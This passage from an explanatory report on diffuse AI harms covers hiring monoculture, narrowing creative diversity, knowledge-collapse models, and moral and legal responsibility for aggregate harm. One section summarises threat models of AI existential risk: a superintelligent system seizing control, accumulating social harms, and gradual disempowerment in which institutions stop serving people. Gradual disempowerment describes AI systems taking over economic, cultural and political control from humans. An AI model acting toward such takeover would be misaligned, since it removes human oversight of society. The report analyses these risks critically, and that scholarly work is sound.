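People rejected from every position they tried could still have been recommended for others. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But an applicant would have had to try about 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Shared screening would thus make the search longer for many people. The data contain no independent measure of the applicants' ability, so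 it is unknown whether they deserved better. The results also come from screening with games, so they may not apply to systems that read résumés.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lower total welfare

Shared algorithms may also hurt the employers who use them. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen even when the algorithm is more accurate than the human judgement it replaces.

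In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The two evaluators make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available. Total welfare is the combined value of the two people they hire.

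If both firms use the same list, the first takes the top name and the second takes the next one down. The second firm does better on average if it has its own, equally accurate list. When both lists have the same person at the top, the second firm takes the next name on its own list and does as well on average as it would with the shared one. When the top names differ, it gets the first choice on its own list, who is better on average than the second choice on the shared one. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a hiring committee with two posts to fill, which may do better to meet again and make a new ranking than to hire its runner-up.

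An algorithm that is only slightly more accurate cannot make up for this loss. Firms may use it anyway, because part of the loss falls on the competitor. A firm that chooses more accurately tends to leave weaker candidates for the other firm.

To see how the incentives work, suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a human evaluator and by 0.46 for the algorithm. The evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm 60 percent. The table gives the average value of one firm's hire.

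| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its own evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses the algorithm | 1.236 | 1.277 |
| This firm uses its own evaluator | 1.229 | 1.241 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and get 1.236 each. They would have got 1.241 each if both had kept their evaluators.

The loss here is less than half a percent, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that in a more general version of the model, firms that choose their own source of advice always achieve at least half of the best possible total. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) The guarantee assumes that a ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If rankings are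 systematically biased, for instance because they place stronger older applicants below weaker younger ones, the guarantee weakens, and with extreme bias there is no limit on the loss.

### Whether monoculture leaves more people without work

Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has since argued that critics overstate the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. In the example of three companies and ten candidates, seven people will be jobless if each company has one vacancy, however the errors are distributed. Nor does a shared ranking mean that a candidate rejected by one employer will be rejected by all of them. Once the first employer has hired its favourite, the next one may hire the runner-up.

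Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied algorithms would let more people through if every firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but they object that this assumes extra jobs. This is a strong objection to treating simulated exclusion as unemployment, but it has much less force outside hiring. A voice assistant can understand one person without misunderstanding another, so reducing shared errors could leave fewer people without a working product.

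Monoculture in hiring can change who gets the jobs. Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When all the firms used one model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because those the model ranked highly could choose among several offers. But in a smaller version with human ratings of the applicants, a single shared model was the worst of the language-model arrangements at placing the best people. The newest models from several companies did best for employers, even though their errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models. So accuracy may matter more than variety when the two conflict.

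Critics also worry that the same people will be left out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, because a decent algorithm would take account of new qualifications and recent work. They also argue that a single algorithm could combine the information in many separate ones and choose better than any of them. Combining them would help less if the separate algorithms shared most of their errors, as the models tested on Colombian law did.

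The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that if a shared system wrongly passes over someone at the start, employers may never try that person and discover the mistake. Separate systems try different people, and in the simulations these systems were better at finding out which of two options was best.

### Whether human decision-makers err more independently

Human employers can also share errors with one another. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which hiring managers overrated attractive candidates and underrated people with non-native accents. Replacing many managers with one model would reduce variety only to the extent that the managers' errors were independent.

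Bommasani and colleagues offer some evidence that employers' decisions were independent of one another. They reanalysed a field experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, and found that total rejections were about as common as independent decisions would predict. But the original researchers had designed the applications to be equally appealing apart from the traits they were studying. Employers therefore had few differences in quality to agree about, which would make their decisions look more independent than with real applicants. Some of the employers probably also used algorithms.

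Other comparisons differ on whether AI models share errors more than people do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In the skin lesion data, however, the two dermatologists were right or wrong together more often, relative to chance, than the two AI models.

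The models' joint failures also depended on skin tone. For the darkest skin, they exceeded the independence baseline by 8.2 percentage points, while for the lightest skin they were 1.5 points below it. The dermatologists' joint failures did not differ significantly by skin tone. The comparison included only two doctors and two older models, so it cannot establish whether people or machines share more errors. But it shows that shared errors can be concentrated in one group of patients even when their overall rate is lower.

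## Effects that reach people through shared ideas, knowledge and institutions

AI can affect people who never use it and never face its decisions, because they share books, websites, public knowledge and institutions with people who do. The evidence is strongest for effects on shared ideas, because researchers can collect and compare texts. It is weaker for knowledge, and the claims about institutions rest mostly on argument.

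### How every text can improve while the set narrows

Collective diversity is how much the outputs of a group differ from one another. Researchers can measure it as the average distance between pairs of outputs. For texts, they usually use a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together.

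Suppose four people each write a short story. A reader rates each story's quality out of 10 and its tone from 0 (pure comedy) to 10 (pure tragedy). The four then write new stories with help from the same AI assistant.

| Writer | Quality alone | Tone alone | Quality with AI | Tone with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Dev | 7 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

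Everyone's story improves, raising the average quality from 5.5 to 7.5, but the average distance in tone between two stories falls from 5.7 to 1. A reader who wants a farce or a tragedy can no longer find one among these stories, even if they have never used AI.

Scoring texts one at a time can't show whether they are becoming more alike. Carla's second story earns a 7 whether or not the other three resemble it, because the reader judges each story by itself. Averaging such scores over thousands of texts doesn't help. Researchers already have the data to detect the change, and would see it at once if they compared the texts with one another.

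### Who supplies the idea

In an influential early study, *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model. According to Mikeda's summary in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), raters judged the assisted stories more creative, but the stories were significantly more similar to each other.

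*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) tested whether the loss depends on what the AI contributes. The study recruited 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each writer wrote four metaphors, such as one for sitting through the most boring class they had ever taken, and briefly explained each one.

One group worked without AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave a second group five suggested metaphors with explanations, which they could copy, adapt or ignore. A third group had to think of a metaphor first, and then received five suggested explanations for it. The researchers measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others its group wrote on the same topic.

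| Similarity of metaphors (1 is a perfect match) | Without AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI suggests explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the AI suggested them, but when it suggested only explanations, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers when working alone, but with AI-suggested metaphors the difference between the two groups was no longer detectable.

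AI polish may still do some harm. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors together with their explanations, both AI groups were more uniform than the group without AI and did not differ significantly from each other. The writers who used AI for polish had kept their own ideas but explained them in a common style.

The experiment may also explain why people might accept the AI's suggestions anyway. A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing which writers had used AI. The suggestions raised ratings for aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points out of 100. Native speakers also gained about 5 points for novelty and surprise, though the gain was larger among their weakest metaphors than among their best. So a writer who wanted a good rating had a reason to use the AI's ideas, even though this made the whole set of metaphors less varied for everyone.

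Mikeda describes creative diversity as a public good for this reason, and argues that users seldom notice its decline because they judge whether a text is well made and have little reason to ask whether someone else would have produced nearly the same one. Mikeda offers this as a framework for future research and has not tested it.

Simulated users would be a poor way to study the problem because they would be too alike from the start. Dong and Yakura told three language models to play people with the same backgrounds as the real writers. The most varied simulated group was 75 percent as diverse as the people who wrote without AI, and all three groups were less diverse than the people who had taken the AI's suggestions.

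### How the loss grows with adoption

In most experiments, everyone in a group has the same access to AI, but real populations contain both users and non-users. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens as the proportion of users changes.

Let *x* be the share of people who use the assistant. If someone picks two texts at random, both come from non-users with probability (1 − *x*)², both come from users with probability *x*², and there is one of each with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The collective diversity of the whole population is therefore

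*D(x) = (1 − x)² × D_N + x² × D_U + 2x(1 − x) × D_M*

where *D_N* is the average distance between two non-users' texts, *D_U* the distance between two users' texts, and *D_M* the distance between a user's text and a non-user's.

Suppose that *D_N* and *D_M* are both 1 and *D_U* is 0.6. Diversity is then 0.996 when a tenth of people use the assistant, 0.90 when half do, and 0.60 when everyone does. The first tenth of the population to adopt it reduces diversity by 0.004 and the last tenth by 0.076, which is 19 times as much. A study done while few people used the assistant would therefore find almost no loss of diversity.

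A little AI use can increase diversity. If assisted texts are unlike anything people write alone, so that *D_M* is 1.1, diversity rises slightly until about a sixth of people use the assistant, then falls.

The formula assumes that non-users keep writing as before. If they start to imitate the assisted texts they read, one person's use changes another person's writing, which statisticians call interference. The loss would then probably be larger.

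Nguyen and colleagues then collected texts to put into the formula. Participants proposed hypotheses to explain odd events, such as stars disappearing one by one from the night sky, or wrote very short stories around three given words. The team collected about 50 texts for each of eight tasks under each of eleven arrangements, 4,400 in all. In some arrangements the AI did everything and the user copied the answer, while in others people and the AI divided the work of coming up with ideas, drafting and writing the final version.

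With a single model and the simpler arrangements, quality generally rose and diversity fell as adoption increased. Diversity fell most when users copied the AI's answer, and it fell less when people wrote the final text than when the AI did.

In one arrangement, the AI offered ideas and people wrote the answers. At full adoption, their hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, although their stories were slightly less varied. The hypothesis result conflicts with the metaphor experiment, in which AI-supplied ideas reduced variety. One possible explanation is that a metaphor is only a few words long, so a writer who accepts the idea accepts almost the whole text. But the two studies also used different tasks and models, and neither tested this explanation.

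In a follow-up on the hypothesis tasks, Nguyen and colleagues let people decide whether to accept AI help, with 50 people in each arrangement. Half of those offered a finished answer took it, and the group's diversity was 84 percent of the level without AI, close to the 83 percent the formula had predicted. Of those offered only ideas, 67 percent accepted, and diversity was 105 percent of the level without AI. The formula predicted diversity well but overestimated quality each time.

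### Attempts to keep the variety

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the single model with a mixture of five models, each told to adopt various personas. Diversity was higher in most arrangements, but the team changed the models and added the personas at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Dong and Yakura doubt that spreading users across AI companies would achieve much, citing evidence that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions.

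*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 247 people each wrote one argumentative and one creative essay. Some had no AI, some had either ChatGPT or Claude, and others had both in different roles. For example, one assistant might supply counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence.

The average similarity between the ideas in different people's essays was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. Compared with no AI, only the increase with one assistant was statistically significant. The difference between one assistant and two, which matters most for the remedy, fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.065). Both kinds of help improved the essays by similar amounts, as scored by a language model whose scores agreed well with those of human raters. More people with two assistants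 said they had felt overwhelmed or confused.

In all of these experiments, strangers recruited online spent a few minutes on small creative tasks. The results are good evidence that AI help can make a set of texts more uniform, and that the effect depends on how people use it. They are much weaker evidence of harm, because none of the experiments measured how the texts affected readers. Dong and Yakura cite other research that links diverse groups to more original science, but more uniform metaphors for a boring class are weak evidence that scientists will make fewer discoveries.

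### Knowledge as a by-product of learning

The case for harm is more direct when people need the shared knowledge to make decisions. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI advice improves each person's decisions today but eventually leaves everyone worse off.

They distinguish general knowledge, which is useful to many people, from knowledge of one person's circumstances. An investor needs to understand how shares and bonds work, and how much risk they can tolerate. People often acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants to fix their own system, but may then post the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, where it helps other people for years.

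In the model, each person's contribution to public knowledge is too small to benefit them, so people decide how much to learn based only on their own circumstances. If an AI system can give them advice that fits those circumstances, they have less reason to learn. Learning less is a sensible choice for them, but it means they contribute less to public knowledge.

That stock needs constant renewal because the world changes. Let *X* be the precision of general knowledge, which is higher when people are less uncertain. In each period, learning adds an amount *L* to the precision, and then change in the world adds an amount *S* to the uncertainty:

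*1 / X (next period) = 1 / (X + L) + S*

If *X* is 1, *L* is 1 and *S* is 0.5, the stock stays at 1, because learning exactly makes up for change. If AI advice then halves learning, so that *L* is 0.5, the stock falls to 0.86 in the next period and eventually settles at 0.78, so it shrinks but does not collapse.

Knowledge would collapse only if people kept learning less over time. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this could happen, because general knowledge makes it more worthwhile to learn about one's own circumstances. For example, someone who doesn't understand markets gains little from working out their own tolerance for risk. A generation that inherits less general knowledge therefore learns less and passes on even less to the next.

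How much AI advice reduces shared knowledge depends on how strongly people respond when learning becomes less rewarding. The threshold in the model is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10 percent cut in the reward for effort reduces effort by about a third. If people respond less strongly, AI advice lowers the stock of knowledge, but it settles above zero. If they respond more strongly, the stock falls to zero when it starts below a certain level, and once AI advice is accurate enough, it falls to zero from any starting level.

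The most surprising result is that making AI advice more accurate can reduce people's long-run welfare. Moderately accurate advice can improve it, but beyond some point, further accuracy harms people more by reducing general knowledge than it helps them by improving the advice.

### What the collapse depends on

Nobody has observed such a collapse. It follows from the model's assumptions, and four of them matter most:

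- Advice about a person's circumstances is worthless without general knowledge.
- People produce general knowledge only as a by-product of learning for themselves.
- AI gives personal advice but adds nothing to general knowledge and doesn't help people share it.
- General knowledge becomes outdated, so people have to keep renewing it.

The last assumption is reasonable in most fields. The first is plausible for a doctor, who cannot do much with a list of symptoms without understanding disease, but less plausible for a patient, who may benefit from being told which drug to take without knowing any medicine.

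The third assumption fits science poorly. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention that AI helps researchers design new proteins, and they relax the assumption in later versions of the model. If AI can generate useful data without human effort, knowledge no longer falls to zero, though it can still decline. The Stone Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which published the paper, makes a stronger claim in its summary, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), that public knowledge will still erode unless AI's own contributions are very large.

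In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins disputes the second assumption. The learners in the model are all alike, and none has the job of producing or maintaining public knowledge. Real societies have people who do this job, and Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in many human populations support the young after their childbearing years. The reward for this work comes from the people they teach, so a chatbot that gives good personal advice doesn't remove it.

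In the equation, such people would add a fixed amount to *L* in every period, however little anyone else learned. Robbins is right that the stock could then never fall to zero, but it could still fall a long way if the fixed amount were small. The objection also depends on AI not affecting these specialists' work, but universities may, for example, hire fewer of them because students can ask a chatbot.

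The direct evidence comes from studies cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that activity on Stack Overflow fell as programmers turned to AI, and that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia about topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. The decline affects people who don't use AI, since a programmer who still searches Stack Overflow will find fewer recent answers. The findings also fit the first half of the mechanism, in which ready answers reduce public contributions.

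The second half, in which a poorer stock of knowledge makes people learn less, remains theory. A count of posts is also a rough measure of knowledge, because some of the missing questions may have been ones the site had already answered many times. Stone Center calls the evidence "suggestive".

The proposed remedies depend on the same assumptions. One is a temporary moratorium on AI agents that give personal advice, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. This would deliberately give people worse advice now to prevent a collapse that may not happen. The other is to improve how people pool what they learn, such as through public forums and open repositories. In the model, this always makes people better off, so it can be justified without knowing how close the tipping point is.

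### When a model learns from the people it has influenced

Knowledge could also deteriorate while people keep contributing to it, if their contributions stop being independent. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible feedback loop between users and the models trained on what they write. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that a policy has failed, and the developer trains the next version on conversations like this one. When the same person reads that claim in the new version's answer, they take it as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects their own opinion.

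Qiu and colleagues model a group of *n* users and one AI system. Each user gives the system's belief a weight *b* relative to their own, and the system gives each user's belief a weight *a*. Everyone also keeps observing the world. The group ends up certain of something false if

*n × a × b > 1*

With 100 users, the echoes grow faster than the evidence once the weights are just above 0.1. Below that threshold, fresh observations eventually outweigh the echoes and the group finds the truth. More users lower the threshold, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people also tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so the condition may not be met even with hundreds of millions of users. The model also assumes that nobody notices the double counting. Fact-checking, for instance, would work against the loop.

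A second theoretical paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, reaches a compatible conclusion. It finds that an AI system that updates too quickly on people's beliefs cannot reliably improve what they learn, and that replacing several specialised systems with one global system makes learning worse in at least one respect.

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with older ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts from users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They counted diversity as high if two randomly chosen concepts tended to be far apart on the tree. The main analysis covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

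If people's ideas were narrowing, the diversity of these value-laden concepts should have fallen over the year. It fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a statistically significant increase. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell with both models. They suggest that the rise with GPT-3.5 Turbo may reflect people learning to use a versatile tool for more purposes.

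They also checked the dates on which the site switched to a new version of a model. If a new version had absorbed its users' ideas and was repeating them, the trend in diversity should have turned downwards then. On the main measure, it did at all three switches the team could study. This is better evidence than the year-long trend, because most other influences change gradually and would not produce a sudden turn on those dates.

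It is still weak evidence for the loop. When Qiu and colleagues followed individual heavy users, all six measures of diversity fell after new versions, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. The team says it doesn't know why the drops occurred. A new version might have been better at certain tasks, so people used it more for those. And the concepts in someone's messages show what they asked about, which may have little to do with what they believe.

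The team also ran simulations in which 100 AI agents repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had learned its views from them. The agents converged on extreme opinions on all four topics tested. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, simulated writers were much more alike than real ones, so these agents may also agree more readily than people would.

### Small losses and existential risk

Some writers think that losses of this kind could add up to a catastrophe. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. When people discuss such risks from AI, they usually picture a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an alternative in which smaller harms, which people normally classify as ethical or social problems, accumulate until they pass a critical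 threshold.

The harms in this scenario include manipulation, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. None would be existential by itself, but together they are supposed to become so because each weakens society's ability to cope with the others. A country could normally recover from a large cyberattack on its banks. Recovery would be harder if many people had already lost their jobs, and harder still if they no longer believed official announcements about which banks were safe. The attack might then set off a chain of failures that the country could not stop.

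Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call a related process gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises their argument before criticising it. As AI systems come to outperform human experts, people lose influence over several parts of society at once. In the economy, AI takes over their work and their decisions. In culture, AI-generated material crowds out what people make. In politics, the state comes to run efficiently on AI and has little need for democratic participation. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, although no AI system ever seizes power. Refusing to use AI would not protect anyone, because non-users depend on the same economy and state.

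This is the largest harm that anyone has attributed to the accumulation of small effects, and the hardest to test. A fall in the diversity of stories or the number of posts on Stack Overflow might be an early part of it or unrelated to it. Researchers can measure the individual losses, but the claim that these losses reinforce one another across a society rests on an argument about how societies work.

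Jedlička objects to that argument, saying that both scenarios contain plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. In the earlier example of Dana, whose trust in her friends declined as she used a chatbot, the outcome depended on whether feedback was stronger than recovery. In those terms, Jedlička is saying that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include the feedback but leave out the recovery.

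The missing recovery would come from people who notice the decline and resist it. English textile workers broke machines in the 1810s, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions. A global and permanent decline would have to overcome all of them.

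The objection makes a smooth slide into disempowerment less likely but doesn't rule it out. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, and that Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt but expect an AI-equipped security force to suppress it. Resistance also requires people to notice a loss and blame AI for it. Workers know when they have lost their jobs, but they are less likely to notice that the answers they find online have become slightly more alike, or that nobody has posted the one they needed.

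People may also blame AI for the wrong things. Jedlička points out that the political effect of a round of layoffs depends less on whether AI caused them than on whether the public believes it did. A backlash could therefore stop a harmless use of AI and leave a harmful one alone. Jedlička also doesn't expect the result to be peaceful, and argues that the worst disruption may come from conflict over what people expect AI to do, before it happens.

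## Who is responsible when no single contribution makes the difference

When a harm comes from millions of small contributions, every contributor can argue that it would have been just as bad without theirs. Philosophers have examined this defence for decades, mostly through examples about pollution, overfishing and torture. It sounds plausible from one chatbot user among a billion, but much less so from a company that supplies the chatbot to all of them.

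### The harmless torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers with a thousand victims. In the "Bad Old Days", each torturer turned a switch on one victim's machine a thousand times a day. No victim could feel the effect of a single turn, but a thousand turns caused severe pain. Each torturer then began pressing a button that turned the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffered as much as before, but no torturer made anyone's pain noticeably worse.

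Parfit thought the torturers acted just as wrongly under the new method, and considered two explanations. One is that each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand victims, which comes to as much suffering as before. The other is that each belongs to a group whose members together cause great suffering, even if none of them causes any alone.

The explanation from tiny amounts works only if pain can get worse without the victim noticing. To show that it can, Parfit described a thousand thirsty men in a desert who share the water from one cart. A thousand people could each add a pint to the cart, and each pint would give every man an extra thousandth of a pint. Once a man has had a tenth of a pint, he can't notice an addition that small. If an unnoticeable improvement were no improvement, none of the last 900 pints would relieve anyone's thirst, and a man who drank a full pint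 would, absurdly, be as thirsty as one who drank a tenth of it. Someone could resist this argument by denying that "at least as bad as" carries over from one step to the next, but they would then have to admit that acts can worsen someone's pain together even if none of them does so alone.

In 1984 Parfit preferred the group explanation because it was less controversial. Parfit (1988) withdrew it in a rough draft, *What We Together Do*. One reason was that we must ask whose acts have some real effect before we can say who belongs to the harmful group, so the group explanation depends on the other explanation. The draft also replaced the torturers with drivers in a city like Los Angeles who fail to repair the purifiers on their exhausts. Parfit argued that this failure is as bad as imposing the same total pollution on one person. The driver may deserve less blame, though, since it can take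 more brutality to hurt one person badly.

Parfit's Bad Old Days case is the better comparison for a single AI company. Each turn of the switch had an effect too slight to notice, but the same torturer made every turn and was clearly responsible for the victim's pain. Each of a model's replies may also have an effect too slight to notice. The company's replies go to many people instead of one, but on Parfit's view that makes no difference to how bad the conduct is.

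### Whether some contribution must make a difference

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that the defence is mistaken even for small contributors. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he sells 25. Most purchases don't change how many chickens farmers raise, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know whether their purchase is that one has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of the purchase is that one more chicken suffers.

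In general, if *n* people's acts together do harm *B* and good *g*, each act has an expected harm of *B/n* and an expected good of *g/n*. Someone who judges acts by their expected results should condemn each act if *B* is greater than *g*.

Kagan argued that the torture machine must have such a trigger too, although it seems to have none. If we asked the victim at each setting whether he was in pain, he would say no with no switches on and yes with all thousand on. His answer would have to change at some switch, perhaps only from a confident "no" to a hesitant one, and that switch would have made a difference to how he felt.

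Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that the boundary between more and less pain may be vague, so there may be no exact switch at which the pain gets worse. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, concludes that this reply exposes serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but does not show that his conclusion is false. Gunnemyr argues that the best theories of vagueness do imply a threshold in every such case, but that the victim may be unable to perceive it. If only perceptible differences matter morally, crossing the threshold may do no harm that counts.

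Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects the appeal to expected results, partly because a contributor's chance of being the trigger may be far smaller than the calculation assumes. If the butcher often throws away unsold chickens and rarely adjusts his order, a customer's expected effect could be well below one chicken.

For AI, this dispute matters mainly to users. A company that retrains its model changes all of the model's replies at once, so it doesn't need to estimate its chance of being the one contributor in 25 who makes the difference.

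### Harm that nobody coordinated

In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky raises a difficulty for the group explanation by asking why a person should count as part of a harmful group if their actions make no difference to the harm. The philosopher Christopher Kutz had answered that people share in a group's action when they intend to do their part in its project. His answer fits the torturers and would fit the staff of a company, but not drivers, who have no joint project of polluting the air, or people who separately ask a chatbot for recipes.

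Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, argues that a good answer has to explain how a contribution could help. If the only point of adding a pint to the water cart were to express solidarity, a person could hold up a supportive banner instead and keep the water. Nefsky suggests that an act can make progress towards an outcome even if it doesn't by itself change which outcome occurs.

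In *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, Kahn (2023) calls a harm "essentially aggregative" when it results from many acts that nobody intentionally coordinated and is worse than the sum of the wrongful harm attributable to each act. Some of these harms begin when a total passes a threshold, as with some effects of climate change. Others have no exact threshold, as when newcomers gradually price poorer residents out of a neighbourhood. In compound cases, the harm requires several different kinds of contribution.

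In Kahn's example of a compound case, 20 people release one chemical into a lake, 30 release another and 40 release a third. Each chemical is safe alone, but the mixture gives off a gas that kills six people. Under Parfit's rule from 1984, only the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths, the 20, would be to blame. Kahn objects that this singles them out unfairly, and that the rule would fail if even one of them ignored it. Under a rule based on Nefsky's work, all 90 should hold back while the outcome is still open. Kahn thinks that in the long run people should organise so that a government or similar authority prevents the harm, because an authority can share out the burden more fairly and get more people to comply.

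The definition of essentially aggregative harm excludes harm done by a collective agent, meaning a group with a shared way of making decisions, such as a company. A billion replies from one model are coordinated in the relevant sense, because one organisation decided how the model would reply. So a diffuse harm from AI need not be essentially aggregative, even when nobody could find it in any single reply.

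### The problem of many hands

Blaming a company leaves open whom to blame inside it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands, because so many officials contribute to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought the usual appeals to hierarchical or collective responsibility distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed judging individuals by whether they helped cause the outcome and whether they have a valid excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion.

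Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) addresses an excuse an AI company could easily make, that if it hadn't done something, someone else would have. If this excuse clears one person, it clears each of the others, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause of harm if it would have been necessary for the harm had no other sufficient act been present. Thompson also does not excuse negligent ignorance. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that exact mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable.

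Thompson accepts that the faults of individuals, even added together, may fall well short of the damage an organisation does. He proposes appointing people in advance to monitor how the organisation works and correct its defects, so that everyone knows whom to blame if the monitoring or correction fails. These overseers should be independent and know the organisation well. The two requirements conflict, because much of the necessary knowledge comes from friendly colleagues inside.

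*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that AI adds less to this problem than people suppose. Writers on AI ethics often describe a responsibility gap, in which an AI system causes damage and no person had enough control or foresight to be blamed. The paper argues that such a gap reduces to one of two older problems. Either responsibility is spread across many people, or we have to accept that a collective can itself be responsible.

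If that is right, existing remedies for the problem of many hands, including Thompson's, should apply to AI as well. But diffuse harm is a slightly different problem from the responsibility gap. The gap usually concerns unexpected behavior by a system, whereas diffuse harm can come from a model that behaves exactly as its developer intended.

### A real harm that no claimant can prove

Someone who sues an AI company has to prove that its product harmed them in particular. Civil courts usually ask whether this is more likely than not, which means a probability above 50 percent. In the earlier example, a slight shift in loneliness raised the share of people in trouble from 2.28 to 2.87 percent. The relative risk (*RR*), or the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it, is 1.26. The chance that the exposure accounts for a given person's trouble is

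*probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR = (1.26 − 1) / 1.26 ≈ 21%*

Of every 100 people in trouble, about 21 would not have been in trouble without AI, but nobody knows which 21. Each of the 100 can show only a 21 percent probability that AI made the difference, so all of them lose their claims and the company pays nothing.

To pass the test, a claimant needs a relative risk above 2, which some American courts have explicitly looked for. In the loneliness example, that requires a shift of 0.31 standard deviations. A shift of 0.30 would put almost 22 million more people per billion in trouble, and all of them would lose in court. At 0.31 they would all win, along with a similar number of people who would have been in trouble without AI.

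The formula depends on four assumptions:

- The relative risk measures cause and effect. If lonely people simply use chatbots more, it will be too high.
- Nothing distinguishes one claimant from another. A person who was already in trouble before using AI has a weaker case than the average suggests.
- AI pushes some people over the line but never keeps anyone below it.
- AI doesn't merely bring forward trouble that would have come later anyway. A count of extra cases can miss people whom it harmed in this way.

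The assumption that AI helps nobody can matter a great deal. In the earlier example, AI made half its users five points lonelier and the other half five points less lonely. The share in trouble rises to 3.65 percent, and the formula gives a probability of 38 percent. But the formula counts only the net increase, which is smaller than the number of people harmed because AI also kept others out of trouble. The true probability for a person in trouble is about 60 percent, which is enough to win.

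The result also depends on what counts as the injury. If AI made every user one point lonelier and the injury is crossing the line, the 21 percent is the chance that the extra point pushed a given person over it. If the injury is the extra point itself, AI certainly injured every user, but too slightly to justify a lawsuit. This is the legal version of the torturers' case, since the harm to each person is either uncertain or trivial.

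A court or compensation fund could instead pay each claimant 21 percent of their loss. The total paid would then match the harm AI caused, but some of the money would go to people AI had not harmed. A British scheme for nuclear workers with cancer works partly like this, making reduced payments when the probability that their work caused the cancer is as low as 20 percent.

The all-or-nothing test may be one reason the companies in the study of filings described earlier so rarely warned investors about harms to society as a whole.

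### Market-share liability

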